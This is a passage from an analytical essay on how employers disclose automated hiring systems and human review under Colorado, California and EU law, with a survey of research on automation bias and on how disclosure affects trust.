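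The regulations also generally require a business to offer people either an opt-out from ADMT for significant decisions or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. An opt-out would have protected the applicant from the parser's mistake if a person had then read her CV. But in hiring, the business need not offer either option if it uses the ADMT solely to assess people's ability to perform the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The employer would surely claim this exception. The applicant could reply that a system that loses years of people's experience does not work for that purpose, but she would first have to find out that it was losing them.

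SB 947, a separate California bill, concerns the use of automated systems in discipline and dismissal, so it would affect employees rather than applicants. Connecticut has taken a smaller step in that area. Mills reports that, since October 1, 2026, employers there have had to disclose in their official mass-layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI.

### Colorado and California compared

| | Colorado | California |
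|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Any size, including nonprofits | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data |
| Systems | Output materially influences the decision | Output substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Areas | Jobs, education, housing, lending, health care, insurance, essential government services and benefits | Jobs, education, housing, lending, health care |
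| Before the decision | Notice that the deployer uses ADMT, with a way to find out more | Data categories, type and use of output, human role, alternative process |
| After the decision | Sent within 30 days of an adverse outcome: the ADMT's role and the person's rights | On request: purpose, how the ADMT processed her data, the output and its use |
| Further details on request | Name, version, developer, data types and sources | Planned use of the output in future decisions |
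| Ways to challenge | Correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable | Opt-out or human appeal, with an exception for some hiring tools |

Some applicants will have rights under both states' laws. Colorado's act protects anyone whose opportunity for a job in the state is at stake, wherever they live, and California's privacy law protects Californians. A Californian applying to a large employer for a job in Denver should first receive a notice that nobody reads low-scoring applications. If the system rejects her, she should receive a letter with her score and the main reason for it. The employer would have to write both the notice and the letter for her, and might find it simpler to send them to everyone.

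## What it means to say that a human was involved

California's notice must state what a human does in the decision, and Colorado's draft rules call for a description of any human reviewers' role. The human's role is the easiest part of the architecture to describe misleadingly, because nearly every system involves a person somewhere, and an employer can truthfully mention that person without revealing how little they did.

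### Two notices about the same review

Suppose the employer adds one step to its chain. Before the rejection emails go out, an assistant in human resources opens a list of the 850 names and scores and clicks "confirm all". The applicant's email now tells her that her application was "reviewed by our team". The employer could have written this instead:

> Software scores every application from 0 to 100 before anyone reads it. For this job, 850 of 1,000 applications scored below 70. An assistant confirmed those 850 rejections together in ten minutes. She saw names and scores but no CVs. She is allowed to stop any rejection but stopped none in the past year. A recruiter read the other 150 CVs for about four minutes each, with the scores beside them. He is allowed to invite anyone in that group, and three of the ten people he invited were outside the software's top ten.

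The longer notice states at which step people are involved, which applications reach them, what they see, how long they have, whether they may overrule the system, and how often they do. Leaving out even one of these facts can mislead the reader. For example, readers told only that the assistant has full authority to stop a rejection may be wrongly reassured. She sees only the number 61, so she cannot know that two years are missing, and she has about 0.7 seconds per person.

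How often people overrule a system is hard to interpret without the other facts. If an assistant never stops a rejection, the system may be excellent, or she may not be supervising it at all. The second explanation is much more likely when she spends ten minutes on 850 people.

Colorado's draft rules would probably accept something closer to the short notice. In one sample disclosure in the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, a software developer who missed a promotion learns that "two human reviewers" reviewed the decision. In another, a student learns that a human reviewer "verified the outcome" of a scholarship decision. Neither learns what the reviewers looked at. The attorney general could still object to "reviewed by our team", because the draft also forbids misleading disclosures. But an employer that copied the samples would have a good defence.

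### The tests in California and Colorado

California's test of human involvement, as Zweifel-Keegan summarises it, requires the reviewer to understand the output, weigh it alongside other relevant evidence, and have the authority to change the result. The assistant has the authority but analysed nothing, so her click would not count as human involvement. The recruiter probably meets the test for the 150 CVs he read, if he understands what the scores mean.

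The employer owes no ADMT notice if its reviewers meet all three parts of this definition. The definition sets no minimum review time and doesn't require a count of how often the reviewer disagrees. A recruiter who glances at each CV for 20 seconds could claim to have analysed it, and an outsider would struggle to show otherwise.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption. It would presume that an output, such as a score or a ranking, materially influenced a decision if the output concerns the person, is consistent with the outcome, and was either reviewed by the decision-maker or used by the system to screen what the decision-maker saw. Fisher Phillips gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top of it.

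Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the third condition confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software would fall under the presumption, so the rule would penalise accurate systems. Crenshaw added that employers would have less reason to pay for human review if it brought them no benefit under the rule.

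The objection is right about single decisions. Suppose the system and an independent recruiter each judge 90% of candidates correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The independent recruiter would agree with the system 82% of the time, and a recruiter who simply copies it would agree 100% of the time, so one matching decision barely separates the two. Over a hundred decisions, the chance that the independent recruiter would agree every time is 0.82 to the power of 100, or about two in a billion. Real recruiters would agree with the software more often than this, because some candidates are obviously strong or weak, but a long run without any disagreement should still arouse suspicion.

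The best answer to Crenshaw is that a presumption only decides who must produce the evidence. The employer knows when the recruiter opened the score, what else he read and how long he took, and the applicant doesn't. Crenshaw proposed making the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent analysis the test. The attorney general would then have to use the same facts to prove, from outside the company, that these were absent.

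An employer can also produce good evidence with little extra effort by having the decision-maker record an independent judgement before seeing the system's output. One version of the presumption in the August notice would have let an employer show that this had happened. For example, a recruiter could read the CV, write down "interview" or "reject", and only then open the score.

The attorney general adopted a later text on November 19, according to the recruiting newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). The text was not yet final in early December, and the suspension of enforcement in xAI's lawsuit lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. As Staney quotes the text, the presumption applies once a deployer reviews a score or ranking before or during the decision. The decision no longer seems to have to match the output for the presumption to apply, and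 a decision that contradicts the output now counts as evidence for the employer. If so, the Chamber got rid of the condition it disliked, but the presumption became broader as a result.

The adopted text includes a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies to him, but he can probably rebut it with evidence of his review. He can't rebut it if he hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else. The evidence can include whether he "had the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review, so a reviewer's time matters in Colorado, although it is one of the facts missing from California's definition.

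An employer that wants to rebut the presumption therefore has to record most of what the longer notice contains. Giving applicants that information would take little extra work, but if the rebuttal succeeds, the act does not cover the tool and so does not require any disclosure. The employer would also be the first to judge its rebuttal, and perhaps nobody else would ever examine it.

CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for a simpler exemption, a presumption that general-purpose AI tools do not trigger the act if a human "retains full decision authority", even if people refer to the output. The assistant with the "confirm all" button would meet that condition. But that authority matters to an applicant only if the person who holds it has the information and time to use it.

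### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company can try to avoid the rule by placing a person between the score and the final decision. European courts have faced this problem too.

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), which the Court of Justice decided in December 2023, that person worked for another company. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely someone is to repay a debt. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving such a score. When OQ asked for information about the score, SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but kept the weights of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

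The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost every instance. The judges also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, OQ would have no one to ask for an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which knew how it arose, would not count as the decision-maker.

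By this reasoning, the vendor in the hiring example may be making the decision for the purposes of Article 22 if the employer's staff reject nearly everyone with a low score, even though the staff formally make each rejection. The 150 applicants whose CVs the recruiter read have a weaker case, because he drew on much more than the score. The judges did not say how much reliance counts as strong, so it is unclear whether the rule applies when a recruiter follows the score in 70% of cases. They also did not have to decide how the rule applies when one company both produces the score and acts on it.

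In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said its employees had investigated first. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the employees' part was much more than a symbolic act. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to give drivers information about automated processing, including the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles it calculated for them.

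The Uber ruling is more useful to the rejected applicant, because the court expected the company to substantiate its claim of human involvement. An employer that relied on "confirm all" would have to describe what the assistant did with each application, which would be very little. The ICO reached a similar conclusion about the managers who only glanced at candidates labelled red.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

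These tests assume that a person with enough time, information and authority improves the decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms and argued that the evidence does not support these policies. People often defer to automated advice, and when they override it, they are frequently wrong to do so. Green also warned that a promise of oversight can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable. He proposed that before deploying an algorithm, public agencies should have to justify using it and show evidence that their planned form of oversight works.

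In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study of a setting close to the applicant's, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations with recommendations from simulated AI systems, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With strongly biased recommendations, they favoured the same group as the system up to 90% of the time. The participants were recruited online and were not professional recruiters, so the exact figure may not apply to recruiters. But a recruiter who works under pressure and sees a vendor's score on every CV has some of the same reasons to defer to the system.

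Training may not solve the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. The doctors knew how to question the system and were free to ignore it, but the errors still lowered their scores.

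*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) provides contrary evidence from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had fed wrong data into some scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides.

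That fault resembles the parser's mistake more closely than anything in the experiments does. The hotline staff could catch it because they had heard the caller and could look at county records, which gave them information the faulty score did not reflect. The human resources assistant had only the score. If the employer had also shown her the CV and given her four minutes, she might have noticed that it listed five years of experience while the summary mentioned three. For errors in data, what the reviewer sees probably matters more than her seniority.

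Most trials also provide little evidence about how reviewers behave after months with the same system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Some people come to trust the system too much, others start ignoring its alerts, and others gradually learn when to rely on it.

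Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect a tool has when someone first uses it from the further change that comes with habit:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose a recruiter makes eight more good decisions per 100 when he first sees the scores, but only three more six months later because he checks them less carefully. The immediate effect is +8, the habituation effect is −5, and the total effect is +3. An employer that tested its recruiters only in the first week would report a gain of eight.

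They also define a "skilling effect", which compares people who lose the tool after using it with people who never had it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found what may be an example among experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors, so something else may have caused the drop. If the AI was the cause, an employer cannot assume that recruiters who lose the scores will judge CVs as well as they did before they had them.

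### Asking for another person to look

Colorado sets its most demanding standard for the review that a rejected person can request. The Colorado General Assembly's act requires the reviewer to be trained and to understand the output's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind it. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft adds that, where feasible, the reviewer should not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. Managers may not steer the result, and the deployer must protect the reviewer from retaliation. ADMT may not assist the review, and Staney reports that this rule is also in the adopted text. The rule removes the risk that the reviewer will copy the score a second time, but it makes the loss of skill a practical concern.

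How much an applicant gets from this review may depend on what she writes in her request. In the draft's example, a shopper applies for a store's credit card at the checkout and is turned down. The reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that her credit score was below the threshold, and does not have to review anything further, including the underlying evidence.

A similar check might not help the woman with the missing years. The scoring model and the cut-off both worked properly on the data they received, so if she writes only that she is well qualified, a reviewer might check those two steps and confirm the rejection.

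If she writes that the employer recorded three years and her CV shows five, she is reporting a different kind of problem. The draft lists transcription among the ways a system can malfunction, in which case the review may include correcting the system and running the decision again. Under the draft, once she has corrected her data, reconsideration also means repeating the decision process with the right figure. A description of the parser would help her see what to ask for. The employer would have to send her the reviewer's decision, the type of review, the factors considered and reasons specific to her evidence.

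### Who takes the blame

A notice that emphasises human review can also harm the reviewer. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person closest to an automated system often absorbs the blame for its failures, even if that person had little control over them. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on how the technology had shaped what they could see and do.

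If the rejection email named the assistant who clicked "confirm all", the applicant would be angry with the wrong person. The employer chose to show the assistant only names and scores, and the vendor supplied the parser. The assistant could not have found the error. Baum and colleagues hold that people are responsible only for recommendations they have an explanation for, which also suggests that the assistant was not responsible.

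An applicant-facing notice should therefore normally give the reviewer's role, powers and working conditions, and name the organisation that set them. Anonymous reviewers may take less care, which an employer can address by keeping their names on file. For reviews that people request, Colorado's August draft would require the deployer to record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available and a written justification, but would not require it to give the applicant the reviewer's name. A regulator could trace a careless review to the person who did it and see whether the employer had given that person a fair chance to do it well.

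### Humans presented as AI

Some companies have hidden human involvement instead of exaggerating it. In April 2025, US prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities and wire fraud. Nate said its AI could complete a purchase on almost any online shop when a user tapped a single button. According to the prosecutors, Saniger raised more than $40 million from investors with these claims, while the automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

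The US Securities and Exchange Commission had issued an order that January against Presto Automation, which sold a system that took spoken orders at drive-throughs. The commission found that Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, although the vast majority of orders needed human help. It also found that Presto had failed to disclose that another company owned and operated the speech recognition in the units it first sold. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

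In both cases, the authorities said the companies had deceived investors, not the shopper whose order a contractor typed in or the driver whose voice a remote worker heard.

Suppose the vendor's parser sends difficult CVs to contract workers, who type in the dates. This might work better, because a worker who looked at both columns could have recorded all five years. But the applicant could reasonably object to a notice that "software extracts your work history". Strangers would have read her CV, and if a worker mistyped a date, she would look for a software fault.

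The GDPR would require the employer to tell her who receives her data, or at least the categories of recipient, but the employer could do this without revealing that the recipients do work the notice attributes to software. Colorado's draft calls for disclosing the role of "human reviewers", and a worker who types in dates is not obviously a reviewer. An architecture disclosure would have to include that worker, whose work changes what the system produces before the scoring model receives it.

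## What disclosure does to trust

A company may hide how its system works because it expects that people would trust it less if they knew. Experiments suggest that they often would. But a company that loses trust by describing its system honestly has not necessarily harmed anyone, because the system may not have deserved that trust.

### Average trust and calibrated trust

Suppose two employers screen applicants with similar chains. Employer A's parser reads nearly every CV correctly, while Employer B's often loses dates. Applicants rate their trust in each employer's screening from 1 to 7. These figures are invented:

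| What applicants receive | Trust in A | Trust in B | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A reassuring text | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| An informative text | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Only the informative text helps applicants tell a good system from a bad one. Their trust is then better calibrated, meaning that it more closely matches how much the system deserves. A study that measured only average trust would still rank the informative text last and the reassuring text first.

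To measure calibration, researchers have to know how good the system is, and few build that into their experiments. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed research on people who make decisions with AI advice. They distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. From 729 search results, they kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. They found that interventions such as explanations improved it in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

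An explanation can make a system seem fairer without helping people spot its mistakes. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that explanations of which features mattered changed how fair people thought the AI was, and that these perceptions were related to how often people followed its recommendations. The explanations did not help people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

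Unlike these participants, a rejected applicant can't accept or decline the system's advice. Her trust still affects whether she asks for a review, and she has more reason to request one from Employer B than from Employer A.

### Telling people that AI was used

Most experiments on disclosure test the effect of telling people that AI is being used. In an influential early experiment, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) had either a person or a voice chatbot make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by about 80%.

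These were real customers with their own money at stake. But a caller who sells more does not necessarily serve customers better, so we can't tell from the experiment whether those who declined to buy were worse off. Chatbots were also much less familiar in 2019 than they are now.

In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested whether people trust someone less after learning that she used AI in her work. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, covering tasks from analysis to art and people such as supervisors, subordinates and professors. Trust fell consistently, including by 18% among investors who learned that a company had used AI to make an advertisement and by 20% among clients who learned that a graphic designer had used it.

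Schilke and Reimann tried different wordings and compared voluntary with compulsory disclosure, but trust fell in every case. It fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. The researchers attribute the effect to legitimacy, because people see AI use as a departure from how such work should be done. Participants mostly judged situations described to them and had nothing at stake themselves. They also judged a person or firm that had used AI for a piece of work, which is not quite the same as judging an employer that had used it to reject them.

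*How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) studied people spending their own money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds creative projects. In August 2023 Kickstarter began requiring creators to disclose how they used AI. Using 35,832 projects from the year before and the year after, the study compared AI-related projects, identified by keywords, with all the others. After the rule took effect, funding for AI-related projects fell by 39.8% relative to the others, and the number of backers fell by 23.9%.

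The two groups had followed similar trends before the rule, which makes the comparison more credible. But a broader loss of support for AI that began around the same time would look like an effect of the rule. The keywords also matched about 15% of all projects, but only about 6% of the projects that ended after the rule took effect included a disclosure. Many of the projects behind the 39.8% figure therefore seem to have disclosed nothing.

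Among projects that disclosed the use of AI, those with specific explanations raised more money than those with vague ones. Wang and Liang tested this in an online experiment in which 67 people rated their willingness to fund a project from 1 to 7. Willingness averaged 4.8 with a specific disclosure and 3.2 with a vague one, mainly because the specific disclosure made the creator seem more competent. In another of their experiments, willingness averaged 3.2 with an excessively enthusiastic disclosure and 4.6 with a more restrained one, partly because readers suspected the enthusiastic creator of exaggerating what the AI could do.

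One recent study seems to point the other way. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to rate summaries of research papers. People had written some of the summaries, a language model had written others, and the rest were human summaries that the model had edited. Half the participants learned which was which, and the other half had to guess. On a trust scale from −2 to 2, the averages were:

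| Summary | Readers who were told | Readers who guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Written by a person, edited by AI | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Written by AI | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Akpinar and colleagues suggest that disclosure may matter more to trust than whether AI wrote the text. The first two rows of the table support this, but the third hardly does, because disclosure made almost no difference there. The tests they report also compare each average with zero rather than comparing the two groups with each other.

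The readers who guessed also differed from an ordinary uninformed audience because the researchers had asked them to look for signs of AI. Many began treating clumsy phrases as clues. Disclosure may have raised trust partly by ending that search. This could matter in hiring, where many applicants already suspect that software rejected them. An employer that says nothing may leave them guessing, much as those readers did.

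### Telling people how the system works

Far fewer experiments explain the process to participants at all. The best known is reported in *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016). Its participants were 103 learners on an online course whose certificates depended on the grades other learners gave their essays. An algorithm adjusted each grade for how harsh and reliable the graders were.

Kizilcec randomly assigned the learners to three messages. The first gave only the grade and attributed it to their peers. The second added that a statistical procedure had corrected for the graders' bias and accuracy. The third also showed each learner the original grades from her peers and how the algorithm had adjusted them. The learners then answered questions about fairness, accuracy, understanding and trust in their peers, which Kizilcec combined into a trust score from 0 to 6:

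| Message | Learners whose grade was lower than expected | Other learners |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When learners saw only their grade, the disappointed ones trusted the system much less than the others did. Adding a description of the procedure eliminated that difference, but also showing the original grades brought it back. Kizilcec found no reliable effect of the messages on learners who got roughly the grade they expected.

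The third message added data about the learner's own case rather than more detail about the procedure, so it was closer to an explanation of the decision. The experiment compared a short account of the process with that account plus personal data. It did not test how people would react to a longer list of steps, so it does not establish that a little transparency builds trust and too much destroys it.

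Kizilcec offers two explanations for the drop. The extra figures may have confused people, or they may have drawn attention back to the disappointing grade. A third possibility is that the figures gave learners a good reason for doubt, since someone who sees that her peers gave her essay 9, 9 and 4 learns that they disagreed. Kizilcec did not check whether trust was lower among learners with less accurate grades, so the loss of trust could have been mistaken or justified.

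The procedure in this experiment was also easy to like because it corrected for unfair graders. Kizilcec notes that an explanation may need to present the method as fair to have this effect. An employer describing the hiring system honestly would have to tell applicants that nobody reads applications scoring below 70, which is unlikely to reassure the 850 people the system rejected.

Later studies of essay grading have had mixed results. Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023), in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust*, gave students either a general explanation of an automated grader or a statement of its accuracy. Neither changed students' trust compared with no explanation. As in Kizilcec's experiment, trust depended heavily on the gap between the grade students expected and the one they got. However, *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust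 in LLM Scoring* (2026) reports that students trusted a language model's grades more after learning about SHAP, the method used to explain the grades by estimating how much each feature contributed to them.

Research on public agencies is somewhat more favourable to explanations. Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, used scenarios about a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud to compare the effects of accessibility (whether outsiders could examine the algorithm) and explanations of the result. Explanations increased trust more. A 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues confirmed that explanations raised trust but found, unlike the original, that accessibility mattered too. The decisions in these studies were hypothetical, so participants may be more forgiving than people who are actually refused a visa.

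Averages can also hide opposite reactions. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), people used a working emotion-detection system. Seeing more of how it worked made some think it more accurate and others think it less accurate. If the two groups are the same size, the average barely changes even though nearly everyone has changed their mind.

The recent study closest to a test of architecture disclosure used news articles. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people on and around a research campus and excluded six who had missed a disclosure, leaving 34. Everyone first read four AI-assisted articles with no disclosure. One group then read articles with a one-line notice, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group read articles with a paragraph that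 described the AI's tasks and the human editors' review, and gave an address for reporting errors.

| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, from 3 to 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Share willing to subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |

The one-line notice had little effect on trust, while the detailed paragraph lowered it a little. The drop in trust scores was statistically significant only for lifestyle articles, and the drop in subscriptions was significant only when the AI had done most of the writing. Because everyone read the undisclosed articles first, tiredness or a growing dislike of the fictional outlet could explain part of these drops. The detailed paragraph also combined several facts, so we can't tell from the experiment whether readers disliked the list of AI tasks,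 the length, or something else.

Still, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed version, and many of the rest wanted a short notice with a link to more detail. Participants liked having the information even though it made some of them trust the outlet less. They also checked more sources, though in interviews they more often said they did this out of interest in the topic than out of distrust.

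Detail probably raises trust when it reveals care or skill and lowers it when it reveals that people did less than readers had assumed. This may explain why detail helped in the Kickstarter study but not in the news study. On Kickstarter, Wang and Liang compared specific disclosures with vague ones, and the specific ones made the creator look competent. The detailed notice in the news study revealed that AI had done work that readers might have credited to a journalist, such as developing the story.

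No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied what people learn about the order of steps or the component models in a system that makes decisions about them. Prajod and colleagues' paragraph listed tasks but named no model, although a few participants asked for this. Nobody seems to have tested whether a rejected applicant trusts an employer more or less after learning that a parser, a language model and a scoring model from three companies handled her CV. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), an earlier research agenda, Yurrita argued that most studies had tested explanations separately from people's right to contest. She called for explanations that also cover why an organisation built and deployed a system as it did.

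### Human review and the right to contest

Employers may hope that mentioning a human reviewer will restore any trust they lose by mentioning AI. Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested this with 267 people who read about an automated loan decision. The researchers varied whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process, whether she could contest the result, and how much was at stake.

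*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to think the applicant had received adequate information, and that the right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. It found no evidence that human oversight affected perceived fairness, and suggests that the mere presence of oversight may not be enough.

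That would be a sensible reaction, because a person who clicks "confirm all" contributes very little. The participants may also have wanted to know what the overseer did. But they were only reading about a loan, and a real applicant might care a great deal whether anyone read her file. A failure to find an effect also does not prove that there is none.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) followed up with *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, which examined different combinations of people and algorithms enforcing a public policy. They first interviewed 21 people, who paid attention to who the decision-maker was, what type of model it used and where the data came from. They then varied all three in an experiment with 223 participants. Only the decision-maker's profile affected how able, well-meaning and honest participants thought the decision-maker was.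 The profile affected perceived fairness by changing how able and honest the decision-maker seemed.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a system's arrangement, because it varied the type of model as well as the human role. It suggests that most people would react more to "a trained recruiter decides" than to the name or type of a component model. But a fact can be important even if it doesn't affect perceived fairness. The parser's weakness with two-column CVs could explain an applicant's rejection whether or not it changes her opinion of the employer.

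Perceived fairness is also easy to exploit. An employer could announce a right to appeal, gain people's trust, and then reject every appeal. To show that trust is calibrated, a study would have to compare people's reactions to a genuine appeal with their reactions to a useless one described in the same words.

### Telling people how good the system is

The best evidence on calibration comes from an experiment in which some AI systems were worse than others. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 paid online participants to make 30 decisions each about whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans, and whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned about 10 pence for each correct answer.

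Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants saw no information about quality. Others saw an accuracy label that was only partly reliable, because a third of the bad systems also had a high accuracy score. A final group of 30 could identify the good systems with certainty.

The value of a partly reliable label follows from simple counting. Suppose four systems are good and six are bad. All four good ones and two of the bad ones have a high score, so the chance that a high-scoring system is good is

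4 / (4 + 2) ≈ 67%

compared with 40% for a system picked at random. In the experiment, the labels had these effects:

| Good systems out of ten | Chance that a random pick is good | Chance that a high-scoring pick is good | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 88% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 40% | 67% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 0.3, not statistically significant |

The labels helped people choose better systems when they delegated, but did not change how often they delegated. A study that measured only how much participants used AI would have missed this benefit.

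Even with full information, the last group delegated just 57.7% of their decisions, though they could always find the one good system in their pool. By answering the rest themselves, they lost about a fifth of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons.

These participants had a little money at stake, but they were choosing a tool for themselves, whereas a job applicant can't choose the employer's parser. She might still use an error rate to decide whether to ask for human review, and the experiment suggests that people can use a simple figure well even if it is imperfect. None of the notices in the earlier experiments on AI use included such a figure.

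### When losing trust is the right response

Whether a fall in trust is a harm depends on what people believed before and what they learned. Suppose an applicant has read "A human reviews applications" and rates her trust in the employer at 6 out of 7. She then learns that nobody reads applications that score below 70, and her rating falls to 3. The employer never deserved the 6, since she gave it for a review that did not happen. The 3 may not be exactly right either, but it is at least based on the process the employer uses.

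Schilke and Reimann's results are harder to judge. When people can't assess work directly, as is often the case, how it was produced is reasonable evidence of its quality. Lower trust can therefore be reasonable, though it looks like prejudice when the work is identical and only the label differs. For example, a student who can't tell whether her essay got the right grade may sensibly trust the grade less after learning that a language model assigned it, if she knows that such models make mistakes. Her reaction would be unreasonable only if she ignored that tired professors make mistakes too.

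People may also care about more than accuracy. Some Kickstarter backers presumably want to support human artists and might withhold their money even if the AI's pictures were better. A job applicant may feel that someone owes her a few minutes of attention before rejecting her. Disclosure lets such people act on what they value, so the resulting drop in funding or trust is not a mistake that better information would correct.

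Lower trust harms people when it leads them to refuse a good system. The participants who ignored an AI that was right 90% of the time lost money. A qualified applicant might likewise opt out of accurate software and get a hurried recruiter who judges her less fairly, or she might not apply at all. The remedy is to give her evidence of the system's quality along with the notice. An employer that has tested its chain on real CVs and compared it with its recruiters can tell her the result. Without that evidence, the employer has no good grounds for complaining that she trusts the system too little.

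### Why deployers may stay silent

Even if the public would be right to trust a system less, its deployer bears the cost of telling them. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by someone else damages trust more than voluntary disclosure does. That gives an honest company some advantage, but only if exposure is likely. The decision can be put as a simple comparison. Silence is the cheaper choice when

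chance of exposure × loss from exposure < loss from disclosure

Suppose a company would lose 10 points of trust by disclosing and 15 by being exposed. Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. In hiring the chance is probably far lower, because a rejected applicant sees only an email. Even the expert readers in Akpinar and colleagues' study, who had the text in front of them, could not reliably recognise AI writing. They guessed right 35 times out of 98, about as often as expected by chance.

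Economists have a more hopeful argument, which Erlei and colleagues call "unraveling". If disclosure is free and anyone can verify it, the best company will disclose its quality, because otherwise people will assume it is average. The second-best company then has the same reason to disclose, and so on, until only the worst companies stay silent and people infer their low quality from that. Employers do not face this pressure, since applicants can't verify an error rate and seldom choose between employers on that basis.

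A legal duty to disclose stops a company from gaining an advantage over more honest rivals by staying silent, provided that someone enforces it. It does not remove the loss of trust, which Schilke and Reimann also found when disclosure was compulsory. Weak enforcement could make matters worse, because people may assume that a company without a notice uses no AI. In Colorado, a 60-day grace period for fixable violations keeps the consequences of being caught minor until 2030.

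What deployers must disclose matters as much as whether they must disclose anything. In the news study, the one-line notice did the outlet almost no harm, but the outlet lost subscribers when it used the detailed one. If a law accepts either kind, most employers will choose "We use AI tools to help assess applications", and an employer that adds "nobody reads applications below 70" may lose applicants to competitors that run the same software. A law that requires every employer to disclose who reads which applications would remove the advantage of giving the vaguer notice.

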